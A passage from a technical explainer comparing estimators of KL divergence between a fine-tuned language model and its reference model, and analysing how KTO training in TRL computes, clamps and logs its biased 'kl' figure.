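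He tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions with equal variance. At a KL of 0.005, a single log-ratio had a standard deviation of 20 times the KL. The squared estimator's standard deviation was 1.42 times the KL, and its bias was only 0.2 percent. At a KL of 0.5, the squared estimator kept little of this advantage, because the standard deviations were 2 and 1.73 times the KL, and its bias had grown to 25 percent.

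For larger drifts, the squared estimator is useless on whole responses. With the film-review numbers, the formula gives at least (13 + 6.76²)/2, or about 29 nats, for a KL of 6.76 nats.

### The control-variate estimator

A *control variate* is a quantity with a known average that we add to an estimator to cancel some of its noise. Here w − 1 works well because its average is zero and it is high exactly when the log-ratio δ is low. Adding it to δ gives the estimator δ + w − 1.

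This value is never negative. The logarithm is concave, so it never rises above its tangent at x = 1, which means log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x. Substituting w for x, with log w = −δ, gives −δ ≤ w − 1, so δ + w − 1 ≥ 0. The value is zero only if both models give the response the same probability.

The estimator is also unbiased on samples from the policy. The average of δ is the KL and the average of w is 1, so the average of δ + w − 1 is KL + 1 − 1 = KL.

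The second proof assumes the policy gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce. If the policy never wrote C and gave A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, w would average only 0.8 over the policy's responses. The estimator would then average 0.036 nats, although the KL is 0.236.

In Schulman's tests, this estimator was unbiased, and its standard deviation was 1.42 times the KL when the KL was 0.005 and 1.7 times when it was 0.5. He concluded that it appeared strictly better than the squared form. At small drifts, δ + w − 1 is close to δ²/2, so its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the KL. With a ratio of 1.42, about 200 responses give 10 percent accuracy however small the drift is. In the three-response example, this estimator needs about 80 responses, compared with 2,100 for the log-ratio.

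The advantage doesn't last as the drift grows. From the formulas that Amini and colleagues derive, adding w − 1 changes the variance for one response by

Var(w) − 2 × [ KL(π‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) ]

In the three-response example, this is 0.207 − 0.354 = −0.147, which removes nearly all of the log-ratio's variance of 0.153. But w is very large for a response that is likely under the reference model and very unlikely under the policy, so Var(w) can be very large too. For Schulman's normal distributions, the formula implies that the control-variate form is noisier than the plain log-ratio once the KL exceeds about 0.63 nats, just above the larger of the two KLs he tested. At 6.76 nats, the control-variate form's standard deviation would be about 860 nats.

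The ratio in Schulman's formula, r − 1 − log r, is also easy to invert by mistake. He samples from a distribution he calls q and defines r as p/q, so in our terms r is the reference probability divided by the policy probability. Inverting the ratio gives 0.078 in the example, which is positive and close to 0.085, so the mistake would be hard to notice. With a KL of 6.76 nats, the same mistake would give an average of at least 850.

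### The exact next-token estimator

The sampled token at each position is one draw from a distribution that the script could have used in full. The exact next-token estimator does so. It keeps the sampled response as context, and at each position t computes

KLₜ = Σ over tokens v of π(v | x, earlier tokens) · log [ π(v | x, earlier tokens) / ρ(v | x, earlier tokens) ]

then sums these values over the response. Each KLₜ is the expected log-ratio of the next token given the text so far, so the sum has the same average as the plain log-ratio. No term is negative, so the total can't be negative either. Statisticians call this kind of replacement Rao–Blackwellization. The protocol of Tang and colleagues uses the same calculation.

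Some noise remains because the contexts are still sampled. The earlier pair of models differ only in when they stop: the policy stops with probability 0.10 at each position and the reference model with probability 0.05. The next-token KL is 0.0207 nats at every position, and the average response has ten positions, so the KL is 0.207 nats. A 30-token response has a log-ratio of −0.87 but an exact next-token estimate of 0.62, which is still too high because the estimate rises with length.

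At any single position, the exact next-token estimator never has higher variance than the log-ratio estimator, provided both variances are finite. Over a whole response it can, although Amini and colleagues state a theorem that it never does. Suppose the policy writes "a" or "bc" with probability 0.5 each, and the reference model writes "a" with probability 0.25, "bc" with 0.25 and "bd" with 0.5, where each letter is a token. Both of the policy's responses have a log-ratio of log 2, so the log-ratio estimator gives the true KL, 0.693 nats, every time. The exact next-token estimator gives 0.144 for "a" and 1.242 for "bc", which average to the true KL but have a standard deviation of 0.55. The theorem's proof uses a separate copy of the response for each position and then replaces the copies with a single response, which ignores correlations between positions.

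This probably matters little in practice. When drift is small, next-token KLs are far smaller than individual log-ratios, so estimates from the exact form tend to vary much less. But its advantage for a particular pair of models still has to be measured, which can be done by computing both standard errors from the same responses.

The extra computation is small. Both models already produce a score for every vocabulary entry when they process the text, and Amini and colleagues show that summing over those scores doesn't change how the running time scales. Memory is a bigger concern. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives typical vocabulary sizes of 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. At 150,000 tokens and 32-bit precision, the scores for a 300-token response take about 180 megabytes per model. A script that only measures drift can use less memory by processing a few positions at a time and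 keeping only the sums.

### Whole responses or single tokens

The squared and control-variate formulas can be applied once to the log-ratio of the whole response, or to each token's log-ratio and then summed. The plain log-ratio gives the same estimate either way, but for the other two formulas these are different estimators, as the stopping example shows (true KL 0.207 nats).

| Estimator | Applied to | Mean | Standard deviation |
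|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Either | 0.207 | 0.51 |
| Squared | Whole response | 0.153 | 0.31 |
| Squared | Each token | 0.253 | 0.014 |
| Control-variate | Whole response | 0.207 | Infinite |
| Control-variate | Each token | 0.207 | 0.014 |
| Exact next-token | Each position | 0.207 | 0.20 |

The infinite entry comes from very long responses. Each extra ordinary token multiplies w² by (0.95/0.90)², or 1.114, and the probability of the response by 0.90. The product is slightly above 1, so longer responses contribute more and more to the variance, which is infinite even though the KL is only 0.2 nats. A real sample would almost never contain these responses, so the standard error calculated from it could look acceptable.

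The control-variate form remains non-negative and unbiased when applied to each token, because both proofs hold at each position. In this example, it even has less scatter than the exact form. But the example is unusually favorable, because every ordinary token has the same tiny log-ratio, while a real policy will sometimes pick tokens to which the two models assign very different probabilities. Still, per-token ratios are usually much closer to 1 than their product over hundreds of tokens, so applying the form per token is safer for long responses.

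### The film-review experiment

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on their film-review models. The reference model was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on IMDB reviews, and the DPO training used 5,000 sampled examples. For each prompt, they generated four responses, formed all six pairs, and used a sentiment classifier to choose the preferred response in each pair.

The 512 test prompts were the first two to eight tokens of other reviews. The researchers divided the 4,000 responses to each prompt into groups of 1, 5 or 10, computed every estimate on each group, and recorded how much the average over all prompts varied.

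| Estimator | Mean | SD, 1 response | SD, 5 responses | SD, 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Control-variate | 6.28 | 2.54 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| Control-variate, tuned weight | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Exact next-token | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

When applied to whole responses, the control-variate form gave estimates that varied about 16 times as much as those from the plain log-ratio. The worst prompts were neutral or negative openings. The reference model often continues those with a negative review, which the tuned model rarely writes, so the few negative reviews in the sample had huge values of w. Amini and colleagues note that the variance of w can be unbounded for some prompts. Multiplying w − 1 by a weight tuned on 1,000 samples, instead of by 1, removed the extra variation but did not improve on the log-ratio.

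They attribute the low mean of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing w. Rare responses missing from the sample would have the same effect. On any sample, the control-variate average minus the log-ratio average equals the average of w minus 1. A gap of −0.48 therefore means that w averaged 0.52 when it should have averaged 1. Since w is always positive, the gap cannot fall below −1 nat. A gap near −1 suggests that the sample contains almost none of the responses that the reference model prefers.

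The exact form reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of responses would. It doesn't reduce the variation between prompts, so it helps less when that variation is large. In the earlier example with 500 prompts, one response each, and standard deviations of 4 nats both between and within prompts, reducing the within-prompt standard deviation by the same proportion would lower the standard error only from 0.25 to 0.22.

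### Top-k approximations

Several papers from 2026 try to get most of the benefit of the exact form using only the k most probable tokens at each position, called the head. They differ in how they treat the remaining tokens, called the tail. In the three-response example, if each response is a single token and k = 1, only A is in the head.

Dropping the tail leaves only A's term, 0.236 nats, which is nearly three times the true value. If we swap the two models, the result is −0.168 when the KL is 0.092. Plain truncation is therefore biased and can give a negative estimate.

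*Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) instead merges the tail into a single symbol. B and C together have probability 0.3 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference model, so the estimate is 0.082 nats. The paper proves that this estimate never exceeds the true next-token KL. It falls short by the policy's tail probability multiplied by the KL between the two models within the tail, here 0.3 × 0.0095, or about 0.003 nats. If the tail has 1 percent of the policy's probability and the KL within it is 0.5 nats, merging lowers the estimate by 0.005 nats per token, or 1.5 nats over a 300-token response.

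Even if the top tokens cover most of the probability, that is only partly reassuring, because how much KL the other tokens contribute depends on both models. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), where a student model learns from a teacher, the teacher's top 16 tokens held most of the probability and took 144 MiB per batch to store.

Zhang and Ba keep the exact terms for the head and add the log-ratio of one token drawn from the tail, multiplied by the tail's total probability. In the example, this gives 0.114 when the draw is B and 0.028 when it is C. The average is 0.085, which is correct, and the standard deviation is 0.041. They prove that the method is unbiased for any k and that its variance at a given position is no higher than that of the sampled log-ratio. A single estimate can still be negative. The token the policy generated can also serve as the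 tail sample, contributing its log-ratio when it falls outside the head, but this adds noise.

Whether to include the sampled tail depends on the amount of data. A drift measurement averages over many thousands of tokens, which reduces the noise but not the truncation bias, so the tail is worth keeping there. Results from training are mixed. In Zhang and Ba's simulations of gradient error, truncation did better with few samples, and the unbiased version, which includes the tail, did better beyond a certain number. In one of their training experiments with k = 32, the two gave almost the same average accuracy, 42.2 and 42.3 percent. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trains probes to read predictions from a model's inner layers. Truncation gave a lower KL at the final layer and used less memory, while a sampled tail gave a lower KL on average and in the early layers.

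Top-k methods may not save time either. *JuDi* (2026), which compares a small draft model's predictions with a larger model's, found that computing the full-vocabulary KL was 1.8 times faster than the fastest top-k version. Finding the top k tokens took longer than summing over the whole vocabulary.

### Choosing by situation

When full logits are available, the exact next-token estimator is the one to use, with the plain log-ratio computed on the same responses as a check. Their averages should agree within the noise, and if they don't, the sampling settings are the first thing to check. The log-ratio is useful here because it can go negative. In the earlier example of greedy decoding from a flattened policy, it gave −0.336 nats, which is an obvious warning. The control-variate form would have given 0.064 for the same text, which looks plausible because the true value is 0.092. If the logits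 are too large to store, an alternative is to save the head of each next-token distribution and merge the tail, but the result should then be reported as a lower bound.

**If only the sampled tokens' log-probabilities are available**, you can apply the control-variate formula to each token, sum over the response, and report the result next to the log-ratio average. If the two differ by more than noise can explain, a few extreme ratios may be distorting the control-variate figure, or the text may not be a fair sample from the policy.

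**When drift is very small**, the exact form and the per-token control-variate form are both far better than the log-ratio, and the squared form is acceptable if a small bias doesn't matter. Rounding becomes the main problem. Rounding errors centred on zero tend to cancel in the log-ratio, but the squared and control-variate forms effectively square them. The earlier BF16 error of 0.0122 per token would add about 0.02 nats to the estimate for a 300-token response, as much as the drift in the 10,000-response calculation. The script should compute w − 1 with `expm1`, because subtracting 1 from a number very close to 1 loses most of the digits.

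When drift is very large, the squared and control-variate forms are poor choices for whole responses. The plain log-ratio works well because its relative error falls as the KL grows. At 6.76 nats, that error is about 2.4 percent with 512 responses. The exact form is more accurate still, if the logits are available. At this point, adding prompts is likely to help more than changing the formula.

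## How KTO training estimates KL, and why the estimate is biased

KTO training has no fresh policy responses, so it can't use any of these estimators, but its log still has a column called `kl`. The trainer computes this value on responses that were written for other prompts. On such text, the average log-ratio can be far from the KL divergence and can even have the opposite sign. Yet *KTO Trainer*, the manual page in Hugging Face's TRL library, describes the column as the average estimated KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. *SLIME* (2026) calls the same quantity "effectively the KL divergence", and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) writes it as a KL in its definition of the loss.

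### The reference point in the loss

As before, δ is the log-ratio of a response. The loss that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed compares δ with a *reference point* z₀:

value of a desirable response = λ_D · σ( β(δ − z₀) )

value of an undesirable response = λ_U · σ( β(z₀ − δ) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, usually 0.1. The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. The loss for an example is its weight minus its value, so minimizing the loss favors δ above z₀ for desirable responses and below z₀ for undesirable ones.

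The reference point comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to some expectation. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the reference point z₀ as the average log-ratio over a chosen distribution of responses. DPO fits this definition, with a distribution that contains only the rejected response. For KTO, they assume that people judge a response against everything the policy might have written, so the distribution is the policy itself and z₀ equals KL(π‖ρ).

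The program treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient, which Ethayarajh and colleagues found makes training much more stable. KTO therefore doesn't penalise KL in the way PPO training usually does. The reference point only controls where the loss saturates, meaning where further changes in δ stop mattering. For each example, the gradient of the log-probability is multiplied by

λ · β · s · (1 − s), with s = σ( β(δ − z₀) )

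and the label decides whether the update raises or lowers the probability. The multiplier is largest when δ equals z₀. With β = 0.1 it falls to 79 percent of its maximum when δ is 10 nats away from z₀, and to 18 percent at 30 nats. A desirable response far above z₀ has little left to teach the policy. One far below z₀ also has little effect, which helps if someone mislabeled it and hurts if it was merely difficult.

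This makes the loss fairly tolerant of errors in z₀. Suppose the true KL is 6 nats but the program uses 0. A desirable response with a log-ratio of 20 then gets 42 percent of the maximum multiplier instead of 63 percent, which changes the training but is unlikely to wreck it. In general, an error of e nats changes the multiplier by at most a factor of exp(βe), so with β = 0.1 an error of 1 nat changes it by no more than 11 percent. But an error of 1 nat would make a drift measurement useless early in training, when the drift may be a tenth of a nat.

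### How the program builds and scores the pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues compute one z₀ for each *microbatch*, the group of examples that a device processes together. With B examples in the microbatch, the steps are:

1. Shift the responses by one place. The first prompt gets the second response, the second prompt gets the third, and the last prompt gets the first.
2. Compute the log-probability of each response under both models, given its new prompt.
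3. Subtract to get the log-ratio of each mismatched pair, and average the log-ratios.
4. If the average is negative, replace it with zero.

Every example in the microbatch then uses the result as its reference point. In the paper, with B in place of the paper's m, the formula is

ẑ₀ = max( 0, (1/B) · Σ over 1 ≤ i < B of log [ π(yⱼ|xᵢ) / ρ(yⱼ|xᵢ) ] )

where j is the index after i and wraps round at the end. The printed range has only B − 1 terms, because it leaves out the last prompt, but the formula divides by B. Taken literally, it would shrink the average by a quarter for a microbatch of 4 and by 3 percent for a microbatch of 32.

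This looks like a notation error. An earlier version of the paper says the average is over the entire batch, and the range would be correct if it started at 0. Hugging Face's August 2025 code also averages over all B pairs, and reimplementations of KTO should too.

The code shifts the responses in the opposite direction from the paper, so that the second prompt gets the first response. This normally makes no difference, but it matters if the dataset lists both responses to each prompt consecutively, as it might after someone splits preference pairs into single examples. If the desirable response comes first, the code's shift pairs the second copy of each prompt with that prompt's own desirable response, while the paper's shift pairs the first copy with the prompt's own undesirable response. Either way, half the pairs aren't mismatched, and the estimate will tend to be too high with the code's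 shift and too low with the paper's.

The units are also easy to confuse. The code sums log-probabilities over the tokens of each response, so the logged `kl` is in nats per response. The same log also contains "rewards" for desirable and undesirable responses, which are log-ratios multiplied by β. With β = 0.1, a logged reward of −0.9 means an average log-ratio of −9 nats. An earlier version of the paper also multiplied the reference point by β, so an implementation based on that version could log a `kl` one tenth as large for the same models.

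### Why the program doesn't use better text

Ethayarajh and colleagues decided against estimating z₀ from responses sampled from the policy, the method used in the measurements described earlier, because sampling is slow. The policy would have to generate responses at every training step, and avoiding generation is one of the main attractions of training on a fixed dataset.

Another option is to use the dataset's responses with their own prompts. This would take even less compute than using mismatched pairs, because the loss already needs those log-ratios. But the dataset contains these responses because they are good or bad answers to their prompts, and training is designed to push their log-ratios up or down. A reference point built from them would therefore move with the examples being compared against it.

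Mismatched pairs avoid much of this problem, and they are well suited to offsetting changes that aren't specific to a prompt. Suppose training makes the dataset's style of writing more likely for every prompt. The log-ratios of both the desirable responses and the mismatched pairs rise, and so does z₀. The policy then makes no progress on the desirable examples until it learns what makes each response a good answer to its own prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain KTO's success in roughly this way, arguing that a generic increase in the reward of desirable examples also raises the KL term.

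For this purpose, z₀ only needs to follow changes that don't depend on the prompt, so it doesn't have to equal the KL divergence. The mismatched average fits the KTO paper's general definition of a reference point, but it uses a different distribution of responses from the one that gives the KL.

### What the average log-ratio estimates

We can work out exactly what the average estimates before clamping. Let m(y|x) be the distribution of the text that the program scores. Dividing both probabilities by m inside the logarithm gives

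average of log(π/ρ) = average of log(m/ρ) − average of log(m/π) = KL(m‖ρ) − KL(m‖π)

where all the averages are over text from m, and both KL divergences are finite. The result therefore compares two distances. It is positive when the text is closer to the policy than to the reference model, and negative when it is closer to the reference model.

If the policy generates the text (m = π), the second term is zero and the first is the drift we want to measure. If the reference model generates it (m = ρ), the first term is zero and the average is −KL(ρ‖π), which is never positive. For text from any other source, the average can equal the drift only by coincidence.

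The three-response example shows how much the source matters. Suppose the mismatched text contains A, B and C in proportions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, because A is an unusual answer to the other prompts.

| Source of the text | A, B, C | KL(m‖ρ) | KL(m‖π) | Average log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.085 |
| Reference model | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 0.092 | −0.092 |
| Mismatched responses | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.209 | 0.581 | −0.372 |
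| Only response A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0.357 | 0.336 |

The models are the same in every row, so the true drift is always 0.085 nats. The mismatched responses average −0.372 because most of them are responses that training made less likely. Text made up entirely of A averages 0.336, as greedy decoding did. A mixture of roughly 66 percent A and 34 percent B would average 0.085, but only by coincidence.

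The bias is largest relative to the true KL when the drift is small. In the next table, the mismatched text is the same, but the policy has moved only part of the way from the reference model's probabilities to its own final ones.

| Share of the full movement | True KL | Average on mismatched text |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.085 | −0.372 |
| Half | 0.021 | −0.152 |
| A tenth | 0.0008 | −0.026 |

After the full movement, the mismatched average is about 4 times as large as the true KL and has the wrong sign. After a tenth of the movement, it is about 32 times as large. When the movement is small, each response's log-ratio is roughly proportional to it. These proportional parts cancel in the average over the policy's own responses, so the KL shrinks with the square of the movement. They generally don't cancel on other text, so the average there shrinks much more slowly than the KL.

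### A change of style as an example

For a more realistic example, suppose a policy has picked up the habit of beginning its responses with a certain friendly phrase. Whatever the prompt, the policy uses the phrase 90 percent of the time and the reference model uses it 10 percent of the time. The models are otherwise identical. A response with the phrase has a log-ratio of log 9, or 2.20 nats, and a response without it has a log-ratio of −2.20. The KL is therefore 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats.

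If a share q of the dataset's responses begin with the phrase, the mismatched average is (2q − 1) × 2.20 nats. That is −1.76 nats when 10 percent of responses begin with it, zero when half do, and 1.76 nats when 90 percent do. The same policy can produce any of these values, depending on the dataset, even though its true drift is fixed. The prompts make no difference in this example, so the error comes entirely from the wrong mix of responses.

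Real mismatched pairs can also combine unrelated prompts and responses, such as a question about tax and a recipe for soup. Both models would give the opening of the recipe a very low probability, but after a few sentences both would mostly be predicting how a recipe continues. KL(m‖ρ) and KL(m‖π) could each be hundreds of nats, and the estimate would be the small difference between them. That difference depends on how training changed the policy's predictions in a situation that almost never arises, so it is a poor measure of how the policy's answers to tax questions have changed.

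### The biases that the paper acknowledges

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe two biases in their estimate. Clamping biases it upwards, since replacing negative values with zero can only raise the average, but it also reduces the variance. A downward bias appears when the policy learns to avoid undesirable responses whatever the prompt. Those responses still appear in the mismatched pairs, where their log-ratios are now negative and lower the average.

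The friendly phrase illustrates the downward bias. Suppose the dataset has equal numbers of desirable and undesirable responses, and the phrase begins 90 percent of the desirable ones and 10 percent of the undesirable ones. The policy learns to use the phrase, as it should. Half of all responses in the dataset begin with it, so the positive and negative log-ratios cancel and the mismatched average is zero, even though the policy has drifted by 1.76 nats.

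The two biases aren't guaranteed to cancel, even roughly. Clamping biases the estimate upward relative to the unclamped average, which may already be far below the true drift. With many mismatched responses in the toy example, clamping raises the estimate from −0.372 to zero, which is still below the true drift of 0.085. With other text, the estimate was too high even before clamping. A logged value could therefore be above or below the true drift, and the log alone isn't enough to determine which.

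The paper also describes a case where z₀ can be set to 0, in which the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable responses. That fine-tuning has already raised the probability of the desirable responses, so KTO mainly lowers the probability of the undesirable ones. I expect many mismatched log-ratios in such a run to be negative and the clamped estimate to stay near zero, even though the policy is still learning and its KL from the reference model is still growing.

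### What happens without the reference point

To test the design, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the supervised version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, then repeated the training without the reference point in the loss. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
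| Supervised model only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |

Removing the reference point lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, slightly more than discarding half of the training data did (last row). KTO still beat DPO comfortably without the reference point. Replacing the value function with the logarithmic form that DPO uses had a larger effect, lowering scores by 11.0 and 9.4 points.

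GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A 4-point drop is therefore not overwhelming evidence by itself, but BBH fell by a similar amount, so the reference point probably helped in this set-up.

The ablation compares task scores, which can be computed without knowing the policy's KL, so it doesn't show that the estimate is an accurate measure of drift. But removing the reference point is the same as fixing it at zero, and clamping also sets a negative average to zero. If the average had been negative throughout training, removing the reference point would have changed nothing. So, unless the drop in scores was noise, the estimate was above zero for at least part of the run.

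TRL offers nearly the same ablation through its `apo_zero_unpaired` loss, which has the KTO form with z₀ = 0. Hugging Face recommends this loss when the desirable responses are better than the model's usual output. In the August 2025 code, a run with this loss records a `kl` of exactly zero at every step because the program never computes the estimate. It's worth checking which loss a run used before interpreting a flat line at zero.

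### How many pairs go into each estimate

A microbatch needs at least two examples, because shifting a single response leaves it paired with its own prompt. TRL's code stops with an error if there is only one. As of August 2026, Hugging Face recommends at least 4 examples per step and an *effective batch size* (the number of examples that contribute to one update of the weights) of 16 to 128.

According to the guidance, a large effective batch doesn't make up for a small per-step batch. Programs often build a large batch by gradient accumulation, which processes several microbatches in turn and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. Each microbatch gets its own z₀. On one device, an effective batch of 64 made from 16 microbatches of 4 therefore uses 16 separate estimates from 4 pairs each, rather than one from 64 pairs. Using several devices helps, at least in the August 2025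 code, which averages the log-ratios across devices. Eight devices with 4 examples each give an estimate from 32 pairs.

The standard deviation of 3.6 nats per response in the film-review experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. If mismatched log-ratios vary as much, the standard error is 1.8 nats for an average of 4 pairs and 0.64 nats for an average of 32. With β = 0.1, an error of 1.8 nats changes an example's gradient multiplier by at most 20 percent, so 4 pairs may well be enough for training. But 4 pairs would be far too few to detect a drift of 0.1 nats, even if the policy had generated the text.

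The order of the dataset also affects the estimate. TRL requires sequential sampling for the KTO loss so that each microbatch keeps the pairs built for it. If the file lists all the desirable examples before the undesirable ones, most microbatches contain only one kind. The estimate may then be high for the first part of each pass through the data and drop to zero for the rest, with no corresponding change in the policy's drift. Shuffling the dataset once, before the program builds the pairs, prevents this. It also separates most responses to the same prompt, so that few of the mismatched pairs combine a prompt with a response to that same prompt.

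## What is lost when the logged figure is clamped at zero

Before KTO's average over mismatched pairs reaches the training log, the program replaces it with zero if it is negative, then averages the results over several training steps. The log can therefore show zero for a policy that has moved a long way, or a steady positive drift when the unclamped average is zero or negative.

### From the batch to the log

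In Hugging Face's August 2025 code, the number takes this path:

1. Each device computes the log-ratio of every mismatched pair in its microbatch and averages them.
2. The program gathers these averages from all devices and takes their mean, which we can call the *raw average*.
3. If the raw average is negative, `clamp(min=0)` replaces it with zero.
4. The loss uses the result as its reference point, and the program stores the same number under the name `kl`.
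5. At the next logging point, the program averages the stored numbers, writes the mean to the log and empties the list.

The program never stores the raw average. The code path for Liger Kernel, a memory-saving add-on, clamps in the same place. So does evaluation on held-out data, whose results go in the `eval_kl` column.

By default, as of August 2026, Hugging Face's trainer logs every ten steps, processes eight examples per device and doesn't accumulate gradients. With those settings, the 2025 code would average ten clamped values for each point on the chart. The code produces one value per microbatch, so accumulating gradients over 16 microbatches would raise the number of values per point to 160.

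Later versions may treat negative values differently. Hugging Face's *TRL*, the library's download page, lists releases up to 1.12.0, and the KTO manual credits a developer with refactoring the trainer. The manual doesn't mention clamping, so we can't tell from it or from the 2025 code what a current release does. You can check by searching the installed version's KTO trainer for `clamp`. A negative `kl` anywhere in a log also shows that the version that produced it doesn't clamp, because an average of clamped values can't be negative.

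### Early training

Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero apart from rounding. The program computes `kl` before it updates the weights, so the first value in the first logged average is also always zero apart from rounding.

After a few updates, the raw average can turn negative if the mismatched text is closer to the reference model than to the policy, as in the three-response example. With enough pairs in each batch, the logged figure would be zero throughout that example, even though the true KL rose from 0.0008 to 0.085 nats.

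The hidden drift can be much larger than that. In the friendly-phrase example, if only 10 percent of the dataset's responses begin with the phrase, the raw average is −1.76 nats and the true drift is 1.76 nats. With eight pairs per batch, fewer than one batch in 2,000 would give a positive average, so the `kl` column would almost always be zero.

The number of zeros doesn't show how far the policy has moved either. While the movement is small, the mean and spread of the log-ratios both grow roughly in proportion to it, so the chance that a batch average is negative hardly changes. In the three-response example with eight pairs per batch, a normal approximation gives 98.6 percent of batches clamped after a tenth of the movement and 99.7 percent after all of it.

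### Four causes of a logged zero

A `kl` of zero can mean that the policy hasn't moved, that the raw average was negative, that the program never computed a KL, or that the learning rate is still close to zero. A reader can usually tell which from other columns in the same log. The most useful are the rewards for desirable and undesirable responses, which are log-ratios multiplied by β. The August 2025 code computes them on the dataset's responses, each paired with its own prompt, and doesn't clamp them.

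| Cause | `kl` | Rewards | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | Zero | Zero, apart from rounding | Any |
| Negative raw average | Zero, or close to it | Clearly nonzero | Above zero |
| KL not computed | Exactly zero for the whole run | Clearly nonzero | Above zero |
| Learning rate near zero | Zero or tiny | Tiny | Near zero |

If the rewards stay at zero well into a run, the weights probably aren't changing, possibly because the updates are too small for the number format. A weight of 0.01 stored in BF16 can only change in steps of about 0.00006, so an update of 0.000001, a typical size at the default learning rate, is lost to rounding. By default, the trainer avoids this by loading a model in 32-bit precision when the user gives its name, but users can override that or pass in a model they have already loaded.

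If the logged rewards are nonzero but `kl` is zero, the policy has drifted and the clamp has replaced a negative average with zero. The rewards don't measure how far the policy has drifted because, like `kl`, they are computed from text that it didn't generate.

**KL not computed.** The run's configuration shows whether it used the `apo_zero_unpaired` loss, which has no KL term.

**Learning rate near zero.** Many runs begin with a *warmup*, a gradual rise in the learning rate from zero. In a linear warmup over 100 steps, the first ten updates use 0 to 9 percent of the full rate. Together they add up to less than half of one full-sized update, so a zero at the first logged point would be unsurprising. The August 2026 defaults have no warmup, so this explanation applies only if someone has set one.

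The `sync_ref_model` option also lowers `kl`, by moving the reference model toward the policy without moving the policy back. When it is on, the trainer by default mixes 60 percent of the policy into the reference model every 512 steps. If the two are already close, this leaves them 40 percent as far apart and cuts the KL to about 16 percent of its previous value, because KL shrinks with the square of the distance. The option is off by default, but a sawtooth pattern in the `kl` column is a reason to check whether it is on.

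### How clamping inflates the average

When the raw average is negative in some batches and positive in others, clamping sets the negative values to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged, so the logged mean is too high. We can calculate by how much if the raw average is roughly normally distributed.

Write the raw average as K = u + sZ, where u is its mean, s is its standard deviation and Z is a standard normal variable. K is positive when Z is above −u/s, and only those cases contribute to the clamped mean. The constant u contributes u times the probability of a positive K, which is Φ(u/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise contributes s times the integral of zφ(z) from −u/s upwards, where φ is the normal density. That integral equals φ(u/s), so

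mean after clamping = u · Φ(u/s) + s · φ(u/s)

With s = 2 nats, this gives the following values.

| Mean of the raw average | Mean after clamping | Excess | Share of batches clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.17 | 2.17 | 84% |
| −1 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 69% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 31% |
| 4 | 4.02 | 0.02 | 2% |

A standard deviation of 2 nats is plausible for small batches, since the earlier rough figure for an average over four pairs was 1.8.

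Clamping does little harm when the mean is at least two standard deviations above zero. When the mean is near zero, most of the logged value is noise. A policy whose raw average is centred on zero appears to have drifted by 0.8 nats, and the figure stays there however long the run continues. Rounding can have the same effect on a smaller scale. If it makes the two models' scores differ slightly at random before any training, the clamped column starts above zero.

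When a log averages ten clamped steps, exact zeros become rare even if the raw average is usually negative, because one positive batch makes the logged point positive. If the batches are independent and the mean is −2 nats, all ten are negative only 18 percent of the time, so 82 percent of the logged points are positive. At a mean of −1 nat, about 97 percent are positive.

### Clamping before or after averaging

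Suppose four consecutive batches have raw averages of 1.5, −2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 nats. Their mean is −0.25, which would clamp to zero, but the 2025 code clamps each value before averaging and logs (1.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Clamping first gives a higher result than clamping the mean whenever the batches include both signs. The logged figure exceeds the unclamped mean by the total size of the negative values divided by the number of batches, here 3/4 = 0.75.

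The code averages across devices before the clamp and across microbatches after it, so the hardware affects the logged value. Suppose each update uses 32 pairs, the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 3.6 nats, and the raw average is centred on zero. With eight devices and four pairs on each, the code clamps one average over all 32 pairs, and the logged value settles around 0.25 nats. With one device and eight microbatches of four, it clamps eight separate averages, and the logged value settles around 0.72 nats. The models, data and effective batch size are the same in both cases. When two KTO runs have different `kl` curves, it is worth comparing their batch settings before concluding that one policy drifted further.

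Smoothing the chart doesn't help, since it only averages the clamped values again.

We also cannot recover the raw mean from the logged one without knowing s. A logged value of 0.80 could come from a mean of 0.8 with almost no noise, a mean of zero with s = 2, or a mean of −1 with s = 3.1. If the log has a separate entry for every microbatch, we can get u/s from the share of entries that are zero. For example, if 69 percent are zero, u/s is −0.5. If the mean of all the entries, including the zeros, is 0.40, the formula then gives s = 2 and u = −1.

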